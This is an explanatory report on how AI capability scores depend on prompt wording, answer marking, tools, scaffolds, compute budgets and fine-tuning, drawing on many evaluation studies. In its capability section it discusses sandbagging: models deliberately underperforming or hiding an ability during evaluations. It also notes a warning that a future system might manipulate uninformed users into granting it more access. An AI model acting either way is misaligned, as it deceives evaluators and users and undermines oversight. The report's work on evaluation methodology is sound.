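# Evaluating general-purpose AI capabilities when they depend on prompting, tools and fine-tuning

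## What a capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Developers, public bodies and outside researchers all run these tests, and the results inform decisions about release. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

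Capability evaluations are hardest to interpret for general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform many tasks, including ones its developer did not plan for. The same trained network can score badly or well depending on the instructions it receives, the software it can use, the computing time it gets and any further training.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows the difficulty on a small scale. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzle to leading models of early 2025 that write out their reasoning before they answer, and asked for every move in text. Accuracy fell to near zero once the stack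 was tall enough, and supplying the algorithm did not help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) puts the limit at five or six disks.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a short test with a different request. Four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Shojaee and colleagues had also used, had to write a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks. Accuracy was very high, and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). With an interpreter, a tool that runs code, a correct program prints all 32,767 moves. This leaves open whether the model itself can solve the puzzle.

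Output length explains some of the discrepancy. Shojaee and colleagues allowed up to 64,000 tokens, which for fifteen disks leaves less than two tokens a move. But they saw the collapse well inside that limit, so length cannot be the whole explanation. Small errors also add up. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time finishes ten disks in about 36% of attempts and fifteen disks practically never. The *Comment* discounts these failures because each move needs only a trivial decision, so the long list tests execution more than problem-solving. That seems right but incomplete, since a model that can write down a procedure but cannot carry it out lacks something that would matter for some uses. Models can also get through very long lists with help. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they made more than a million moves without a mistake when software organised their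 work.

### Model, agent and system

It can be unclear whether a claim about capability refers to a model or a system. A model is the trained network without the surrounding software. A system is a model together with its prompts, tools, surrounding software and permissions. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and other components. A score for ChatGPT is therefore not a score for GPT-5. An agent is a system that pursues goals by taking actions and using tools, with little or no human oversight. It depends on a scaffold, the software that runs a model in a loop, passes it tool results and manages its memory. In the Tower of Hanoi case, the model wrote a program, and the system that combined the model with an interpreter solved the puzzle.

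The boundary between a model and its test conditions is partly a convention. The network only assigns a score to every possible next token. Any text-based test also needs separate software to split the user's text into tokens and pick the next token using the scores. A workable rule is to count whatever stays the same in every test as part of the model and whatever evaluators vary as part of the test conditions.

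*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It maps existing practice and divides an evaluation into seven elements: the target, the task, the subject under test, the inputs, the judging of outputs, the measurement and the analysis of results. It separates the subject's "identity conditions", such as its architecture, its version and whether it is a fine-tuned variant, from its "operational context", which includes tools, settings such as output randomness, and limits on tokens or queries. It places prompting techniques under the inputs.

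Two scores for the same model can differ because it was tested in different configurations. A configuration is a particular choice of prompt, tools, scaffold, computing budget and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, changes the network's parameters and so, strictly speaking, produces a new model. Including it in the configuration lets an evaluator ask what someone could get the original model to do.

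### Capability, performance and propensity

Performance is what a system did in a test, while capability is what it would reliably succeed at if it tried. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Whether the Hanoi models had an interpreter is one such condition, so a claim that they can or cannot solve the puzzle is incomplete without that detail.

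An answer may also be marked wrong because of an unlucky run, an ambiguous question or a scoring program that misread the reply. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore equates capability with a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, and treats one failed item as an observation that is not yet enough for a diagnosis.

*Position* (2025) argues that evaluators should state their theory of how a capability turns into a score. Psychologists have several such theories. In one family, cognitive diagnostic models, a person who has the skills that a question requires answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip, and a person who lacks them guesses correctly with probability g. If s is 0.1 and g is 0.25, the two people will score about 90% and 25% on a long test, and the examiner can tell them apart.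 This works if slips are more or less random. The Hanoi failures, however, followed from the answer format the experimenters asked for, and more questions in the same format would have produced more of them. Theories built for human test-takers need adapting before they fit AI, as *Position* also concludes.

Propensity is what a system tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that evaluators need both to explain and predict behaviour. More capability does no harm on a test item, so one difficulty level per item is enough. An item that tests a propensity needs a lower and an upper bound, because too much caution, for example, can spoil a result just as too little can. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) sets out such items. To locate a model, the evaluator uses system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's own)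 to shift it along a scale from −3 to +3 and compares its responses with the bounds. Propensities, like capabilities, therefore depend on the configuration.

A model can score low on a task it is capable of doing. If it refuses a request, for example, it scores zero on that request, whatever it could have done. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models performed below their capabilities during evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging. To interpret a low score correctly, an evaluator needs some way to tell whether the model performed as well as it could.

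### What "trying" means for a model

Philosophers have long explained human abilities with a conditional. To say that a person can swim, for example, is to say that she would swim if she tried. A version for AI models replaces trying with a condition that doesn't assume the model has a mind. On this conditional account, a model has a capability if, under some set of test conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is aimed at the task. This excludes refusals and answers recited from the training data, because neither is aimed at the task.

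The account includes a behavioural test: the output should change when, and only when, the evaluator changes something that matters to the task. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, starting the stack on a different peg should change the moves, but rewording the rules without altering them should not. A model that had only memorised a published ten-disk solution would keep giving it after the stack had moved. The evaluator excludes outputs that fail this test, calculates the success rate on the rest, and repeats the procedure under several sets of conditions. Reliable success under one set is enough to establish the capability.

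When developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, they mostly reduce how often it attempts them. Its success rate when it does attempt them stays about the same, which is why a cleverly worded prompt can bring the harmful behaviour back.

The weak point is the test of whether the model is trying. A model could work out the right sum and then deliberately alter the last digit. Its output would still change with every relevant change to the question and stay the same under every irrelevant one, so the evaluator would wrongly record a genuine attempt that failed. Mistakes are most dangerous in this case, where the model is hiding an ability. Evidence from inside the network might reveal the deliberate error, but Bengio and colleagues judge that current methods for explaining how models produce their outputs remain unreliable. In a task such as translation, almost any change to the text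 is relevant, so the evaluator can hardly check whether the model ignores irrelevant changes. If only a few outputs pass the test, the success rate is also based on very little data.

A model that never attempts a task under any prompt is a harder case. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it sounds odd to say that it can do the task. For safety purposes, saying that it can may be more useful, because further training could make the model attempt the task again.

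Because a capability only has to appear under "some set of test conditions", a success can prove that it exists, but no finite number of failures can prove that it does not, since the next prompt might work. Bengio and colleagues also conclude that it is difficult to show with high confidence that a system cannot perform a dangerous task, because performance depends so heavily on the particular prompt and test examples.

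### Affordances

The interpreter in the Hanoi example is part of the network's surroundings, not part of the network or an instruction to it. Such things are usually called affordances. The term comes from the psychologist James Gibson, who used it for the opportunities that an environment offers to a particular creature. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a chair, which an adult can sit on and a toddler can climb, so an affordance depends on both the environment and the creature.

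*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines an AI system's affordances as the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to it. Access to an email server is one example. A model may be able to conduct a correspondence, but it cannot do so without the server, and an evaluation that withholds the server will not reveal the capability. Affordances can also change after an evaluation, and the same work warns that a future system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more.

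Sources define "capability" differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, defines capabilities as the actions a system can carry out with the tools and resources it has, and affordances as its components and design. By this definition, a system disconnected from its email server loses the capability to send email. As the *Playbook* uses the term, the system still has the capability but can't exercise it. A risk assessment that says a system "lacks the capability" to contact outsiders could therefore mean that it can't do so with its current tools, or that it couldn't do so even with an email server. Only the second meaning offers any reassurance about what happens when somebody reconnects the server.

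### A score as a function of model and configuration

For a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule, let S(m, c) be the share of tasks that model m solves in configuration c, averaged over repeated runs. The configuration includes the model's affordances, in the form of tools.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, also ties capability to a stated condition. It defines a model's capability on a task as the probability of success given what the experimenter does about the task's prerequisites. The experimenter can supply no intermediate results, correct ones or false ones, and each choice gives a separate probability. For example, if a model asked to count the red cars in a photograph fails unaided but succeeds once told where the cars are, it has trouble finding the cars but can count them.

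S(m, c) also depends on how often the model attempts the tasks. If a model attempts half of the tasks and succeeds on 90% of its attempts, S(m, c) is 45%, while its score under the conditional account is 90%.

An evaluator can calculate three quantities from S. The stated-configuration score is S(m, c₀) for one configuration c₀ that the evaluator describes in full. The budgeted maximum is the highest value of S(m, c) over all configurations within a budget B. The in-use average is Σ w(c) S(m, c), where w(c) is the share of actual use in configuration c. The following table gives invented numbers for one model on one set of tasks.

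| Configuration | Cost to set up and run | Share of actual use | S(m, c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | $1 | 60% | 20% |
| Prompt with worked examples | $5 | 25% | 35% |
| Code interpreter | $20 | 12% | 70% |
| Interpreter and scaffold with retries | $400 | 3% | 85% |
| The same, after fine-tuning | $6,000 | 0% | 95% |

Several different scores can correctly describe the same model. The score is 20% if the stated configuration is the bare prompt. If these five options are the only ones, the maximum score is 70% for a budget of $50, 85% for $500 and 95% for $10,000. The average in use is 0.60 × 20 + 0.25 × 35 + 0.12 × 70 + 0.03 × 85, or 31.7%.

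A buyer needs the stated-configuration score. For example, a firm that plans to give its staff the model with a code interpreter should look at the 70%, not at the score a laboratory achieved with a $6,000 set-up. The stated-configuration score is also useful to anyone who wants to repeat a result. It is less reliable for comparing different models, because a prompt that suits one may lower another's score, so testing both with the same configuration can be unfair.

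The budgeted maximum matters when evaluators want to know what someone determined to get the most out of a model could do with it. Suppose the tasks in the table were steps in a cyberattack, and the developer was deciding whether to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) for anyone to download and retrain. The 20% figure would be a badly misleading basis for that decision. The developer would need the maximum at the budget of the attackers it has in mind. Because the maximum can only rise as the budget grows, it is not very informative unless the budget is also reported. It can also rise after release, with no change to the network, as users use more computing power for each answer. Evaluators cannot run every configuration, so they have to search, and the best score they find is a lower bound on the true maximum.

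The in-use average is the right measure for forecasts about the public at large, such as how many wrong answers will reach customers or how much work the model will take over. It depends on users' habits as much as on technology. If the company in the example switched the interpreter on by default, and five-sixths of the people on the bare prompt then moved to it, the average would rise from 31.7% to 56.7% with no change to the model. This calculation assumes that everyone brings the same mix of tasks, which is doubtful, since people who build elaborate set-ups probably do so because their problems are harder.

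What an evaluation measures also depends on its tasks. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that pre-deployment test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Differences between the configuration tested and those in use can account for some of the gap. Other causes include test questions that leaked into the training data and multiple-choice formats that reward shortcuts. Changing the configuration can also cause problems that the test does not measure. In one study they cite, models fine-tuned to sound warm made errors such as unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions.

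## How the wording of a prompt changes a score

The prompt is the easiest part of a configuration to change. Rewording a question takes seconds and doesn't change the model, its tools or its computing budget. It can still change scores a lot, partly because the model answers differently and partly because the grading software misreads some of the answers.

### From one question to many prompts

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, each usually stored with some answer options and the correct answer. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question asking which animal does not lay eggs, with chickens, dogs, frogs and turtles as the options. To put the question to a model, an evaluator needs a template, which is a text with gaps for the question and the options. Writing a template involves choices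 that don't affect which answer is correct. The numbers of versions below are invented.

| Choice | Examples | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | "Select the correct answer", "Which option is right?" | 5 |
| Label before the reply | "Answer", "ANSWER" | 2 |
| Separator after the label | colon, double colon, dash | 3 |
| Option markers | A., (A), [A], 1. | 4 |
| Worked examples | none, one, five | 3 |
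| Request to reason first | no, yes | 2 |

These choices already give 5 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 720 prompts for one question about eggs.

Worked examples are solved items of the same kind as the question, placed before it in the prompt. Evaluators call using them few-shot prompting, or zero-shot prompting if there are no examples. The examples show the model both how to do the task and how to format its reply.

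Asking a model to reason before it answers can change the answer, because the model produces its reply one token at a time and each step it has written can influence the next. One template in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) allows only the letter of the correct option, while another tells the model to think step by step and put the letter on the last line. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) traces the technique to two papers from 2022. In the first, worked examples that spelled out their reasoning substantially improved results on arithmetic and commonsense tasks, and in the second, a short trigger phrase produced the reasoning without any examples. Developers have since trained models to reason without being asked, so the request now matters less for the strongest models, though it can still matter for small ones. In *Composition Collapse*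 (2026), Qwen2.5-7B gave the same final answer to only 24 of 122 questions under three versions of the reasoning and format instructions.

### From a reply to a mark

There are three common ways to score a model's answer. The evaluator can skip the written reply and take the permitted answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. A program can use a fixed pattern, such as "the last number in the text", to find the answer in the reply and compare it with the answer key. Or a second language model, usually called an LLM judge, can check whether the reply matches the key.

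Using a fixed pattern to find the answer in a reply can badly misstate a model's accuracy. In a test described in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered 1,319 school mathematics problems once, and three programs marked the same replies. Taking the last number as the answer gave an accuracy of 90.4%, taking the number after a set marker gave 87.9%, and looking for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.6%. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, found that a model called Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its whole reply had to match the answer key and 80.0% when only the beginning had to.

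Such errors affect some languages, tests and models more than others. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a marking program that treats every full stop in a number as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, so a German "1.000", meaning one thousand, would become 1. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), the pattern search failed on 0.1% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's replies to one set of science questions, and on 25.2% of its replies to GPQA, a harder set. If failures count as wrong answers, the second test looks harder than it is. The marking method can also change which model ranks higher. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-27B beat Qwen-3-32B on a general knowledge test under pattern matching, but lost to it when people or an LLM judge marked the answers.

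### The spread across equivalent prompts

The first large measurements date from 2023 and early 2024. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the instructions and worked examples fixed and changed only the formatting: separators, spacing, capital letters and option markers. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with models from the LLaMA-2 and Falcon families. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and for LLaMA-2-13B the gap reached 76. On a task with four possible labels, replacing the colon after "passage" and "answer" with a space raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would have got about 25%, so the low score can't be explained just by the model not knowing the answers. GPT-3.5, tested on 320 formats, had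 a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, changed the instructions themselves. They had GPT-3.5 write paraphrases, checked them by hand, and kept about 240 for each of ten simple language tasks and 175 for each of fifteen harder ones. Including a third benchmark with human-written paraphrases, the study covered 39 tasks and 20 models. On all ten simple language tasks, the models' rankings were only weakly consistent from one paraphrase to another. For 15 of the 25 tasks with machine-written paraphrases, they found two wordings of the instruction that ranked most pairs of models in opposite orders.

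These models are now several generations old. Later work traces part of the spread in scores to how answers were marked, and finds that many newer models are less sensitive to rewording.

### Two models that swap rank

One of Mizrahi and colleagues' tasks is to write a word without a given letter. The scores fit a test of 26 questions, one for each letter of the alphabet. Two instructions, which differ in a single verb, gave these results for Falcon-Instruct-7B and Flan-T5-XL:

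| | Falcon-Instruct-7B | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| "...does not include the letter" | 81% | 42% |
| "...does not have the letter" | 19% | 73% |
| Mean | 50% | 58% |
| Range | 19–81% | 42–73% |
| Best case | 81% | 73% |

An evaluator who wrote "include" would report that Falcon was almost twice as good as Flan-T5-XL, and one who wrote "have" would report that it was far worse. Flan-T5-XL has the higher mean score, but Falcon has the higher best score. The range doesn't rank the models, but it shows that Falcon's score depends more on the verb. With only 26 questions, Falcon's eight-point lead in the best case is a difference of about two questions. The change in ranking between the two verbs is less likely to be due to chance, although Mizrahi and colleagues picked this pair of instructions to illustrate large differences.

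Which score to report depends on how it will be used. A company that will put one fixed template into a product can choose the best one for its model, so it needs the best-case score. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that a developer describing a new model to the public should report the mean, because it shows how well the model performs across varied wordings. These scores can differ widely. On a rhyming task, Falcon reached 74% with its best instruction but averaged 17%. The mean equals the in-use average from the previous section only if people use the wordings equally often, which is not a safe assumption.

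The best-case score also tends to be too high, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Suppose 240 paraphrases of an instruction all had a true accuracy of 50%, and the evaluator tried each on its own random sample of 100 questions. The best would score about 64% on average. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise checking the best-scoring instruction on new questions.

### Estimating the whole distribution

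Running every template on every question is expensive. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic subjects, has about 14,000 questions, so running 100 templates would require about 1.4 million replies. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, a method that estimates the scores of all 100 templates from a small fraction of those replies.

The method borrows from educational testing, where examiners estimate the ability of pupils who answered different questions. Each template i gets a number θᵢ for how well the model does with it, and each question j gets a number βⱼ for its difficulty. The probability of a correct answer is then

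P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))).

The probability is 50% if the two numbers are equal, 73% if θᵢ is larger by 1, and 88% if θᵢ is larger by 2.

The evaluator first runs a sample of template–question pairs, chosen so that every template and every question appears about equally often. A standard statistical fit finds the values of θ and β that best explain the right and wrong answers. The formula then gives the probability of a correct answer for each pair the evaluator did not run. Averaging the observed results and predicted probabilities gives an estimated score for each template, and sorting these scores gives the distribution. Polo and colleagues treat the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as the low end for a user who knows little about prompting. The estimate requires as many model answers as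 two to four ordinary runs with one template, although the extreme percentiles need more data than the median.

The formula gives each template a single number, so a template predicted to do better on one question is predicted to do better on all of them. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that this is often false. Across four models, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example, and a single template was rarely best or worst throughout. PromptEval can still estimate averages well, because gains on some questions offset losses on others, but its predictions for a single question are less reliable.

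Averaging also hides variation within a test. Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 prompt templates and found that the choice of template made a fairly small difference to the overall score, but within single subjects the gap between the best and worst template was typically around 10 points.

### How much of the spread comes from marking

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid marking. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and marked the answers both by conventional methods and with an LLM judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under conventional marking, which here meant comparing the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points, compared with half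 a point under the LLM judge. Some templates ask for a reply such as "I have chosen option B", which probably makes the model unlikely to begin with a bare "B", even when it knows the answer.

Two further results support the argument. On a mathematics benchmark whose marking program recognises equivalent expressions, conventional marking was about as stable as the judge. The judge also cut the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from the period of the early studies, from 14.1 points to 1.8. The early data also hint at the problem, since Sclar and colleagues found that 24% of small format changes moved accuracy by at least five points when the start of the reply had to match the key, but only 11% did when they compared probabilities.

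(Hua and colleagues also state that Gemma-2's accuracy under the judge varied by 0.17. Twelve scores with a standard deviation of 0.005 cannot lie more than about 0.025 apart, so this is probably a misprint for 0.017.)

The study's data don't support the stronger conclusion that templates have minimal impact on whether an answer is correct. Human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark, each asked with all 12 templates. On GPQA, only 52% of the questions got the same mark every time, so for nearly half, changing the template changed whether the answer was right. Over all six benchmarks, 73% got the same mark every time. The averages stayed steady because the changes cancelled out. Rankings were not fully stable either. For the four open models on GPQA, the average correlation between the rankings from different templates rose from 0.15 to only 0.50, where 1 means identical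 order. The study is reassuring for evaluators who want an average over many questions, but those who want to know whether a model can carry out a particular dangerous step should still ask in several ways.

The wording of an LLM judge's prompt also affects its judgments. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two versions of a judge's instructions on ten questions, and the judges preferred the same response under both versions on only seven or eight of them. Polo and colleagues tried 100 judge prompts, and the ranking of four models changed in 36% of them. Those judges had to decide which of two responses was better. Hua and colleagues' judge had the easier job of comparing an answer with a key, and it agreed closely with the human annotators.

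### Whether newer models are less sensitive

Measurements from 2026 suggest that ordinary rewording has little effect on the strongest models' scores, but untidy text still lowers them. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. The table gives the average loss in percentage points under the worst alteration of each kind. "Padding" means stray spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt.

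| Model | Typos, spacing and similar | Padding | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

These figures probably overstate the damage somewhat, because Romanou and colleagues ran each test once and the worst of several noisy scores is low partly by chance. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step helped only a little: the most harmful word-level changes lowered its score by an average of 2.4 points instead of 2.8. In 63% of cases, a single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models tested.

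In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) found almost no effect from prompt style. Eight reasoning models answered 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three prompts: a plain question, detailed instructions from an "expert", and an instruction to give only the answer letter. No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between prompts. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, which left little room for improvement. But two small models scored only about 57% and 63%, and their results also changed by less than two points. All eight models could reason before answering under every prompt, which may be why the wording mattered so little.

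More capable models also seem less sensitive to wording. On the counting problems in *CombEval* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored nearly as well when it had to answer correctly under both of two wordings as when it had to under only one, while the scores of GPT-5.1 and two other models fell noticeably more. Qin and colleagues studied 50 open models and found lower sensitivity in larger models, in models fine-tuned to follow instructions and in prompts with worked examples. They also split each answer's score into contributions from combinations of words, such as "lay" with "eggs". Even when a new template left the answer unchanged, most of the important contributions shifted substantially, so a stable answer does not show that the model reached it in the same way.

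On open-ended tasks, which have no answer key, rewording the prompt can change the ranking of even the newest models. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the novelty of imagined creatures. Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 4.26 to 3.07 with the original prompt, but lost by 4.50 to 5.07 when the prompt described a being that had "evolved" on its planet. The scores for the reworded prompt come from only ten responses per model, and "evolved" may have hinted at what to write.

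## How tools, scaffolds and computing time change a score

A multiple-choice question needs only one reply from the model, while an agent repairing a program or booking a flight needs dozens. Between replies, the scaffold controls what the model reads, which of its requests take effect and when the run stops. Swapping the scaffold can nearly double a model's score or make no measurable difference. More computing time usually raises the score, by an amount that depends on the kind of task.

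### One run of an agent

Suppose an agent has to repair a bug in a program and can use a command line. The run is a loop:

1. The scaffold puts together the text for the model to read: standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the bug report and a record of the steps so far.
2. The model replies with a proposed action, such as a command that runs the program's tests.
3. The scaffold checks the reply and, if it contains a valid and permitted command, executes it.
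4. The command's output comes back, and the scaffold adds it to the record.
5. The loop starts again. It ends when the model submits its repair or the run reaches a limit on steps, tokens or time.

The model only produces text, so a sensible action it proposes can fail because the scaffold misreads it. A run can also end normally without achieving much. So Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, recorded both whether an agent finished normally and how well it did the task. On ClawMark, a benchmark of multi-day workflows, the model Kimi K2.7 finished normally in every attempt with the Codex CLI scaffold but scored only 12 out of 100. With the DeepAgents scaffold, it finished normally in 53% of attempts but scored 59.

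The tools determine which actions the model can take. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared three scaffolds, or harnesses. The mini-SWE-agent scaffold offers only a command line, while Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for searching and editing files.

The scaffold also supplies the memory. A model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold sends the whole record again at every step. If the instructions and tool descriptions take P tokens and each step adds a tokens to the record, n steps send

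nP + a × n(n − 1)/2

tokens in total. The record's share grows with roughly the square of the number of steps, so a scaffold with short instructions can still be expensive. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take 16,600 tokens and mini-SWE-agent's only 800. But on hard software tasks DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 104 steps with Claude Code and 141 with mini-SWE-agent. By the formula, mini-SWE-agent sends more in total once each step adds more than about 360 tokens, and in Liu and Han's runs it did use the most.

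When the record approaches the longest text the model can read, some scaffolds replace the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. Because mini-SWE-agent doesn't do this, 11 of 45 attempts in one run with Qwen3.8-27B ended when the record grew too long. Most of those attempts were at tasks that the model also failed with the other two scaffolds, so compaction would probably have added few successes.

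Whether a scaffold retries after a malformed or incomplete reply can affect the score. If a reply hits the length limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. On a set of 445 software tasks, 34 of Qwen3.8-27B's attempts with OpenCode ended with a cut-off reply, and 33 of those failed. The model scored 8 to 9 points lower with OpenCode than with the other two scaffolds, and the cut-off replies probably explain much of the difference.

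A scaffold can also have the model produce several candidates and select one. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, describes one such scaffold, Triframe, in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). At every step, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action. Other scaffolds run the whole task several times and choose among the final answers.

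### Converting a gain into training compute

Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare, since ten extra points on a mathematics test may represent more or less progress than ten on a reading test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the addition. The calculation has four steps:

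1. Measure the score p of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Measure its score p* with the addition, such as a tool or a scaffold.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a plain model of the same family would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model scores 40% on an arithmetic test without a calculator and 55% with one, and that other models from the same family, without one, score 46% with twice the training compute and 55% with five times as much. The calculator's compute-equivalent gain on this test is then 5, because it raises the score as much as five times the training compute does.

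Davidson and colleagues used published results, which often gave only a lower bound, rather than running their own experiments. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned through fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it outscored GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. The table gives some of their other estimates. The one-time cost is a share of the original training compute, and the running cost is a multiple of the compute used for an ordinary answer.

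| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | over 20 | about 0.1% | 1× |
| Worked examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | none | 5× to 50× |
| Step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10× |
| An agent scaffold (LATS) | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80× |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200× |

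These gains apply only to particular tasks. A calculator doesn't help on a history test, whereas extra training compute tends to improve performance broadly. InstructGPT, an early model fine-tuned to follow instructions, had an estimated gain above 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tests. The gains would also be smaller for today's models, which are already trained to use tools and to reason.

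In an experiment from March 2024, METR gave versions of GPT-4 a set of 195 tasks, including programming, system administration and research questions, with up to 500,000 tokens for each. With a basic scaffold, GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks after its initial training and 30% after OpenAI's further training. The 5% is probably too low, since METR spent only a day or two on prompting the version without further training. Adding more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at each step raised the further-trained version's score from 30% to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Two more elaborate open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than the basic one with the same model.

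### One model under several scaffolds

Newer comparisons cover many more models and scaffolds. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. With the same model, scaffolds built for one benchmark usually beat a general-purpose scaffold. They did so in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents use scientific papers' code and data to reproduce their results, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software repairs. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with another.

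In December 2025, the leaderboard's team reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that changing the scaffold had nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

With CORE-Agent, the team's own scaffold, the newer Opus model scored lower than the older one. With Claude Code, it scored higher and cost about half as much to run ($87 rather than $169, according to the leaderboard's pages for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code*). Correcting marking errors then raised the Claude Code score from 78% to 95%. The team was unsure why the scaffold mattered so much. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions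 may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

Yet in METR's 2026 comparison, the same Opus 4.5 did no better with Claude Code than with ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results. METR measured time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks an agent can complete with a given reliability, counted in hours of skilled human work. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples, about as often as expected by chance. GPT-5 did better with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5% of samples, and neither difference was significant. METR points out that developers built Claude Code and Codex mainly for work alongside a human user. GPT-5 with Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present.

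Part of the disagreement between such results may be chance. Two runs of the same agent rarely solve exactly the same tasks, and most comparisons include only one run per scaffold. Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and repeated many runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, a typical repeat changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. With so few tasks, a true difference of 13 points between two scaffolds would be statistically significant only about half the time. CORE-Bench Hard also has 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1's nine-point drop with Claude Code amounts to four tasks and could easily be chance. Opus 4.5's 36-point gain amounts to 16 tasks, which is hard to explain by chance.

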